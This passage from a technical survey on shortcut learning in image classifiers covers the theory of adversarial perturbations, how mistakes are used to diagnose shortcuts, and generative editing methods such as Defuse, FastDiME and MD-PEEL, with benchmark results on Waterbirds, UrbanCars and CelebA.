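with positive weights $\lambda_n$. An attack on this boundary adds or subtracts a multiple of $\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n$, so every perturbation is a weighted sum of the whole training set. If each perturbed image gets its target $t_n$ as its label, a new network trained on these images classifies $z$ by the sign of

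$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n \langle x_n, z\rangle}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} + \varepsilon\, \frac{F(z)}{\lVert \sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\rVert}$$

where $\lambda'_n$ are the new network's weights. The first term is the effect of the visible images with their wrong labels. With random targets, its contributions largely cancel when there are many images. The second term is a multiple of the first network's own decision function. This supports both sides, because the new network does imitate the first one, as Wallace held, but what it imitates is built from the training images. In Wallace's own experiment $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the new network has to learn from whatever in the unaltered images misled the first.

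*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same researchers, drops the assumption about right angles and proves similar results for any data, provided the network is wide enough. The perturbations do not always contain enough information for a network to learn from. When Kumano and colleagues added them to random noise instead of photographs, new networks trained on the result reached about 30% accuracy on MNIST but only 10%, the chance rate, on CIFAR-10.

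*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) gives another proof that supports Ilyas and colleagues. It shows that standard training learns mainly the non-robust feature when the data has a certain structure.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful non-robust features are when networks train without labels. They built one version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust features and another that contained mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version with four methods, one that uses labels and three that don't. They then measured the accuracy of a simple classifier that used what each network had learned, relative to the accuracy after training on the original images. The lowest relative accuracy across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

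Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", meaning they help only with one way of training. In support of this, adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods. But the low scores may partly have a simpler cause, which is that training without labels does little to preserve a faint pattern, even one that predicts the label well.

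In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. An attack can then change many overlapping features slightly, and the changes add up. They suggest that a new network can learn from the perturbations because the perturbations combine features that are useful in themselves. In toy models, more overlap made networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They could not vary the overlap directly in a real image network. They also say that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

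### True labels and predicted labels in diagnosis

For diagnosing shortcuts, the choice between true and predicted labels matters more than whether anyone perturbed the images. Suppose a reference classifier distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds by the background alone, and 900 of 1,000 images show the usual background:

| True label | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 450 (prediction: waterbird) | 50 (prediction: landbird) |
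| Landbird | 50 (prediction: waterbird) | 450 (prediction: landbird) |

The mistake set consists of the two groups of 50. With true labels, land always goes with "waterbird" and water with "landbird", the reversal that Predict then Interpolate uses. Replacing the true labels with the predicted ones pairs water with "waterbird" and land with "landbird", so the shortcut fits all 100 labels, compared with 90% of the labels in the full data.

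A new network that learns the background rule from the 100 images with predicted labels scores 90% on the full 1,000, the same as the reference classifier. If it learns the background rule from the same images with true labels, it scores 10%. The bird in each image matches the true label, not the predicted one, so a network that learned from the birds and the predicted labels would get all 1,000 images wrong. As in the fixed-target experiments, the outcome depends on which feature the network learns.

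The same contrast holds for adversarial examples. Nakkiran points out that an attacker could perturb each training image towards the next class but keep its true label. Because the labels are symmetric, a network trained on these images should learn the perturbations in reverse and misclassify ordinary images. It should assign 43.7% of test images, the figure from Ilyas and colleagues, to the previous class, such as cats to "bird".

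Cross-risk minimization (XRM) uses both kinds of label, predicted ones while the twins train and true ones to form the mistake set.

High accuracy after training on predicted labels does not show that the reference classifier used a shortcut. Wallace's first network had trained for only two epochs, and its labels may have reflected partly learned shapes as well as backgrounds. His test images came from the same source as the training images, so learning either would have raised accuracy. To tell them apart, he would have needed test images with backgrounds typical of a different class.

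Predicted labels can still be useful for testing a target model directly. With two classes they add nothing, because a target that gets an item in the mistake set wrong must give the same answer as the reference classifier. With ten classes, the target could give any of nine wrong answers. If it usually gives the same one as the reference classifier, that is better evidence of a shared feature than a low score alone, unless the answer is a mistake most models would make, such as "dog" for a cat.

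## From mistakes to newly generated images: Defuse, FastDiME and PEEL

Most of the methods so far take their examples from an existing dataset, so they depend on how many exceptions to the shortcut it contains. In Waterbirds, for example, giving more weight to the 56 images of waterbirds on land adds no new images. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) notes that group DRO and similar methods struggle when the rare groups are too small or unknown.

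The shortage is worse when there are several shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 small photographs with four added shortcuts (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating). Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time, independently of the others. All four were therefore expected to point to the wrong label in only about one image in 160,000, so the training set probably contained no such images. On the worst group of test images, Just Train Twice (JTT) scored 0.2% and group DRO 34.4%. When Alavi redrew all four shortcuts at random on every training image, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% possible from the animals alone.

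Researchers can easily redraw images when they added the shortcut themselves. For other shortcuts, an image generator can make the missing examples. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) edit each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A person or another model then checks whether the true class has changed too. For example, an edit meant to make a blond woman dark-haired sometimes produces a blond man. Because his hair is still blond, the image is added to the training data with the label "blond". Each new image starts from a different photograph, so the rare group, in this case blond men, becomes more varied as well as larger.

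### Defuse: searching for natural-looking failures

Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Defuse*, look for failures that the dataset does not contain. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and can turn a code back into an image. A small change to the code of a handwritten 6 might make the digit thinner, whereas an ordinary adversarial perturbation leaves it looking the same. Defuse has four steps:

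1. Add a little random noise to the code of each training image and decode the result. Keep the new image if the classifier's prediction differs from the original label.
2. Cluster the codes of these failures, using a method that estimates the number of clusters from the data.
3. Generate ten images from each cluster and have five people label each one. If their majority label contradicts the classifier on more than half of the ten, give the whole cluster one label.
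4. Generate 256 images from each of these clusters and fine-tune the classifier on them together with the original data.

People have to check the labels because the noise can change the digit itself. If it turns a 5 into a real 6, a classifier that predicts "6" is right.

| Dataset | Clusters | Accuracy on clusters, before and after | Test accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 29.1%, 96.4% | 98.3%, 99.1% |
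| House numbers | 6 | 31.2%, 99.9% | 93.2%, 92.8% |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 27.8%, 85.6% | 98.7%, 97.7% |

The clusters are easy to interpret. One contains thin 6s that the classifier mistakes for 1s, and another contains 50 km/h signs that it mistakes for 80 km/h signs. Fine-tuning on individual failures without clustering reached only 58.3% on the digit clusters and 65.4% on the house-number clusters. This comparison gives Defuse an advantage, because its fine-tuning images came from the same clusters as the test images. For traffic signs, the error rate on the ordinary test set rose from 1.3% to 2.3%.

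A cluster of failures does not necessarily indicate a shortcut, because some of the images are probably ambiguous. For house numbers, the majority label received an average of 67% of the votes on images in these clusters, compared with 83% on other images. The search also makes only small changes to an existing image's code, which can make a 6 thinner but are unlikely to move a cow from a pasture to a beach.

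### FastDiME: editing one suspected shortcut

If someone already suspects a particular shortcut, they can edit it in or out of images and measure how the target model's predictions change. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) does this for medical images. A classifier that diagnoses an enlarged heart from chest X-rays might rely on pacemakers, which many heart patients have. The paper's method, FastDiME, removes or adds a pacemaker in an X-ray while trying to leave everything else unchanged.

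FastDiME uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It first adds noise to the X-ray. During the denoising, a separate classifier for pacemakers steers the image towards "no pacemaker", and a penalty keeps it close to the original. That classifier needs a clean image to work on, so an earlier method, DiME, generated a complete one at every step. FastDiME instead estimates the clean image directly from the noisy image $x_t$:

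$$\bar x_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ decreases as the noise increases. For 1,000 faces, this cut the computing time from about 12 hours to 46 minutes. In the later steps, FastDiME also restricts changes to the region that differs most from the original.

To test the procedure, Weng and colleagues trained three target models for each task, with the suspected shortcut present in 100%, 75% or 50% of the training images with the positive label. At 50%, the shortcut carried no information about the label. The table gives the average absolute change in the target model's confidence after the edit.

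| Task | Suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the bias in the training data, as it should. But confidence also moved by 0.12 in the heart model trained on balanced data, so a change of 0.15 is weak evidence of shortcut learning by itself. The signed change is more informative, because random disturbances cancel out. Removing a pacemaker lowered average confidence by 0.40 in the most biased heart model and by 0.14 in the 75% model, and left it almost unchanged in the balanced one.

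Weng and colleagues argue that comparing accuracy on images with and without pacemakers cannot show which feature the model uses. If pacemakers usually appear with text markers, either could explain the difference in accuracy. Editing the image can separate their effects if the edit changes only the pacemaker. But a generator trained on biased data might also shrink the heart while editing the pacemaker, and some of the edited faces in the paper changed in other ways besides the smile. To reduce this risk in the medical experiments, Weng and colleagues trained the pacemaker classifier only on images of diseased patients.

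### UrbanCars: removing one shortcut can strengthen another

FastDiME tests one shortcut at a time, but a model may use several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car against an urban or rural background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both conflict with it in only 0.25% of the images.

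The table shows how far accuracy falls below the in-distribution average when the background, the object or both point to the wrong label.

| Method | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
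| JTT, first model trained for one epoch | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first model trained for two epochs | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

Reducing the model's reliance on the background increased its reliance on the object, and reducing its reliance on the object increased its reliance on the background. The JTT rows show that a mistake set can change within one epoch. After the first epoch, an ERM network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of validation images and the object on 60.6%. After the second, both figures were about 71%. Mistakes collected after one epoch therefore mainly reveal reliance on the background, while those collected after two better reveal reliance on the object.

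### The additive rule

Alavi explains this effect with a simple model. The label is binary, the core feature and the shortcuts are independent given the label, and the classifier is linear. If a feature matches the label with probability $p$, its strength is the log-odds $s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training on images in which an edit has set a shortcut at random "covers" that shortcut, so its weight falls to zero. For a group of examples whose core feature points to the right label, the margin is

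$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{matching}}} s_j \;-\; \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{conflicting}}} s_j$$

and the classifier gets the group right exactly when $M > 0$.

In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature matches the label 80% of the time and has a strength of 1.39. Three shortcuts, which we'll call background, object and watermark, match the label 95%, 88% and 60% of the time and have strengths of 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41.

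| Group | Nothing covered | Background covered | Background and object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the object conflicts | +2.74 | −0.20 | +1.79 |
| All three conflict | −3.96 | −1.01 | +0.98 |

When nothing is covered, the classifier gets the first group right only because the background outweighs the misleading object. Covering the background therefore makes it get the whole group wrong. The worst group's margin still rises at every step, and Alavi proves that covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model. Covering all of them is unnecessary once the core feature is stronger than the remaining shortcuts combined.

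Real networks broadly follow the rule. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second shortcut. Covering only the background lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Covering both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In the cat and dog experiment, 97.6% of the significant changes had the predicted sign. But groups whose conflicting shortcuts were all covered also lost 8.5 points on average, when the rule predicts no change. The animals in that experiment are hard to recognise, and matching shortcuts had been helping.

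### How many bad edits training can tolerate

An edit may accidentally change the core feature, for instance by repainting a waterbird as a landbird while the label stays "waterbird". If a share $\delta$ of the edits do this, the core feature matches the label with probability $p - \delta(2p-1)$ instead of $p$. Let $R$ be the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts. In the simple model, every group stays correct only if

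$$\delta < \delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}, \qquad \sigma(R) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}$$

In the example above, suppose only the watermark is uncovered. It matches the label 60% of the time, so $\sigma(R) = 0.6$ and the limit $\delta^*$ is $0.2/0.6$, or one bad edit in three. If everything is covered, the limit is one in two. If only the background is covered, $\sigma(R)$ is 0.92, which exceeds $p$, so the worst group fails even if every edit is perfect.

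Fewer bad edits are tolerable when the classes are unbalanced. On Waterbirds with the watermark, the formula allows 10% bad edits when only the background is covered, but 5% lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi corrected the formula for the smaller class's 21% share of the data, which reduced the limit to 3%. Training until the model fits every example is even riskier. In a simulation with noiseless data and an uncovered shortcut, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

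### From mistakes to a tested hypothesis

PEEL stands for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn. The basic version starts from a hand-written list of possible edits, whereas the mistake-driven version, MD-PEEL, derives them from the classifier's failures. One MD-PEEL run on Waterbirds produced the hypothesis "a sea background".

MD-PEEL first builds a trouble set of up to 200 validation images per class, made up of the classifier's mistakes and its correct predictions with the smallest margin (the gap between the scores for the two labels). In this run, the classifier mislabeled 49 of the 200 waterbirds in the set. The comparison set, called the history, contains the 500 training images per class that the classifier gets right with the largest margin. Over three runs, 64% of the waterbirds in the trouble set were on land, compared with 1% in the history.

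A vision-language model then writes a one-sentence description of every image. CLIP scores how well each common noun or adjective from these descriptions fits each image, and a statistical test finds the words whose scores differ between the two sets. A language model also compares 50 descriptions from each set. A larger language model merges the findings into hypotheses, and MD-PEEL keeps eight per class. For waterbirds, the top hypothesis was "a sea background", which was more common in the history.

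The language model next discards hypotheses about the object itself and keeps those about its surroundings. This step determines what counts as a shortcut, which cannot be done from inputs and labels alone. It is not reliable, since the model kept "a tern" as part of a landbird's surroundings.

Each remaining hypothesis becomes two instructions, one to remove something and one to add it. In the version with known operators, the language model matches these instructions to one of the benchmark's own editing operations. It matched "a sea background" to a background swap, which keeps the bird and replaces everything around it. "A tern" matched no operation, so that hypothesis was not tested. Removing the sea from 100 history images lowered the margin by 7.41 on average, and adding it to 100 trouble images raised the margin by 4.82. "A forest background" led to the same swap and the same numbers,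 so the test shows that the classifier relies on the background in general rather than on the sea in particular.

An audit checks whether the edits preserve the label. The background swap leaves the bird unchanged. If an audit of 50 edits finds none that change the label, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such edits is 5.8%, well below PEEL's limit of 15%.

The effect also has to exceed that of a placebo edit, such as replacing one water background with another. History images have unusually large margins and trouble images unusually small ones, so almost any large edit moves them towards the middle. Averaged over both classes in this run, placebo swaps lowered the margins of history images by 1.87, while real swaps lowered them by 8.65. Alavi originally compared real edits only with slight blurring and brightness changes, and 10 of 30 placebos passed that weaker test. Alavi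 added the placebo comparison after the main results were known. It rejected all 64 placebos in a new check and kept all 34 real edits from the first round.

MD-PEEL then trains a new network on images with randomly swapped backgrounds. Over three runs, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.1% to 93.5%. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 74.1% to 94.4%, while accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 95.9% to 93.5%, as expected when the network relies less on a helpful background. MD-PEEL repeats the search on the new network, and on Waterbirds it found no further shortcut.

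### Known operators and generated edits

With known operators, the language model only has to choose from a short list that includes the right answer. The fully generated version has no such list, and it usually locates the object with a segmentation model and has an image generator repaint the surroundings. The table gives worst-group accuracies. Spawrious consists of pictures of dog breeds, with the location as the shortcut. Among methods that use group labels, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains a network's last layer on group-balanced data, is the best in every row except the first Spawrious row, where group DRO is the best.

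| Benchmark | ERM | MD-PEEL, generated edits | MD-PEEL, known operators | ShortcutProbe | Best with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% | – | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% | 88.5% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | – | 82.4% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 73.2% | – | 55.1% | 80.1% |
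| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 46.5% | – | 32.7% | 44.1% |

Generated edits beat ERM on five of the six benchmarks but trailed exact edits by 14 to 22 points wherever both were possible. ShortcutProbe, which generates no images, did better on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA. CelebA is the only one of the six benchmarks that consists of ordinary photographs, and generated edits failed there. In one run, the audit rejected the direct gender edit because it often changed the person's hair colour or identity, which left "beard" and a sports stadium as the supposed shortcuts. In the other two runs, no hypothesis survived, so the method returned the ERM model.

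Discovery worked better than editing. With known operators, MD-PEEL confirmed the right operations in every run, though in one run it found the watermark only after covering the background. With generated edits, its final hypotheses included at least one true shortcut in 15 of 18 runs, but never the watermark. The count depends on the scoring method. When scored by keywords that Alavi fixed in advance, the first run succeeded on four of five datasets (counting Spawrious as one), or on two if plurals such as "watermarks" are not accepted.

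The method also needs a validation set that contains exceptions. On many-to-many Spawrious, the classifier made at most five validation errors per class, and unusual locations were about as common in the trouble set as in the history.

On MNLI, MD-PEEL found only style features, never negation or shared words. There was evidence for negation, since in one run "no" appeared in 46% of the confidently classified contradictions and 4% of the troublesome ones, but the language model mostly described such differences as style. Training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting gave 64.7% on HANS, against 62.8% for MD-PEEL's selection and 59.0% for ERM, so discovery brought no benefit over using all 12.

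### Errors of automatic checkers

Generated edits need an automatic checker, but Alavi found that such checkers can miss most unintended changes to the object. In a pilot on UrbanCars, the editor InstructPix2Pix altered the car in 81.0% of its edits. Checking with a vision-language model did not help, since the car was altered in 81.4% of the edits it accepted. On Waterbirds, checking lowered the share of altered birds only from 79.0% to 63.7%. Repainting only the area outside the object almost eliminated these changes.

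The remaining problem was that some edits did not make the intended change. In the Waterbirds pilot, the checker marked 92.5% of the repainting edits as carried out, but a separate background detector found the intended change in only 53% of the accepted ones. In the main test, between 14% and 43% of accepted edits changed the true type of background. These figures understate the success rate because some hypotheses did not call for such a change.

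A checker may also rely on the same shortcut as the classifier. Without training on the task, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 71.0% on Waterbirds. Alavi used CLIP to check an adversarial method, in which a network learns edits that change the classifier's prediction while CLIP still recognises the object. In the cat and dog experiment, that network replaced most of the picture with stripes. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that had altered the animal, and 92% of those that had altered the bird on Waterbirds with the watermark. The method gave no reliable gain over ERM, and with a perfect checker it found almost no useful edits.

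### Edited pairs and real mistakes as evidence

An edited pair shows the same bird on two backgrounds, so a difference in the prediction comes from the background or from the editing itself, which a placebo can control for. A mistake set shows different birds, some of which are hard to recognise for other reasons. Alavi's results on Waterbirds show how much this can matter:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Predictions changed by a background swap |
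|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| IRM | 77.1% | 15.7% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 12.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 9.6% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 8.4% |
| MD-PEEL, known operators | 93.5% | 1.9% |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 6.5 points without making the model noticeably less sensitive to the background. It classified more waterbirds on land correctly but fewer landbirds on water. DFR and MD-PEEL have similar worst-group accuracies, but a background swap changes more than four times as many of DFR's predictions as of MD-PEEL's. This comparison favours MD-PEEL because it was trained on the same kind of swap.

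Edits can also reveal a shortcut that is hard to see in the mistakes. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, but none of the validation photographs of cartons do. A ResNet-50 got 48% of the validation cartons right, compared with 76% across all classes. Someone looking through its mistakes would see ordinary cartons and might not think of a missing watermark. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while overall accuracy fell to 49.4%.

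However, an edit tests only the feature that someone thought to change, and it can miss even that one when other shortcuts favor the same prediction. With eight shortcuts added to the cat and dog images, changing any one of them altered at most 1.3% of the ERM network's predictions. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured the change in the margin found all eight in every run.
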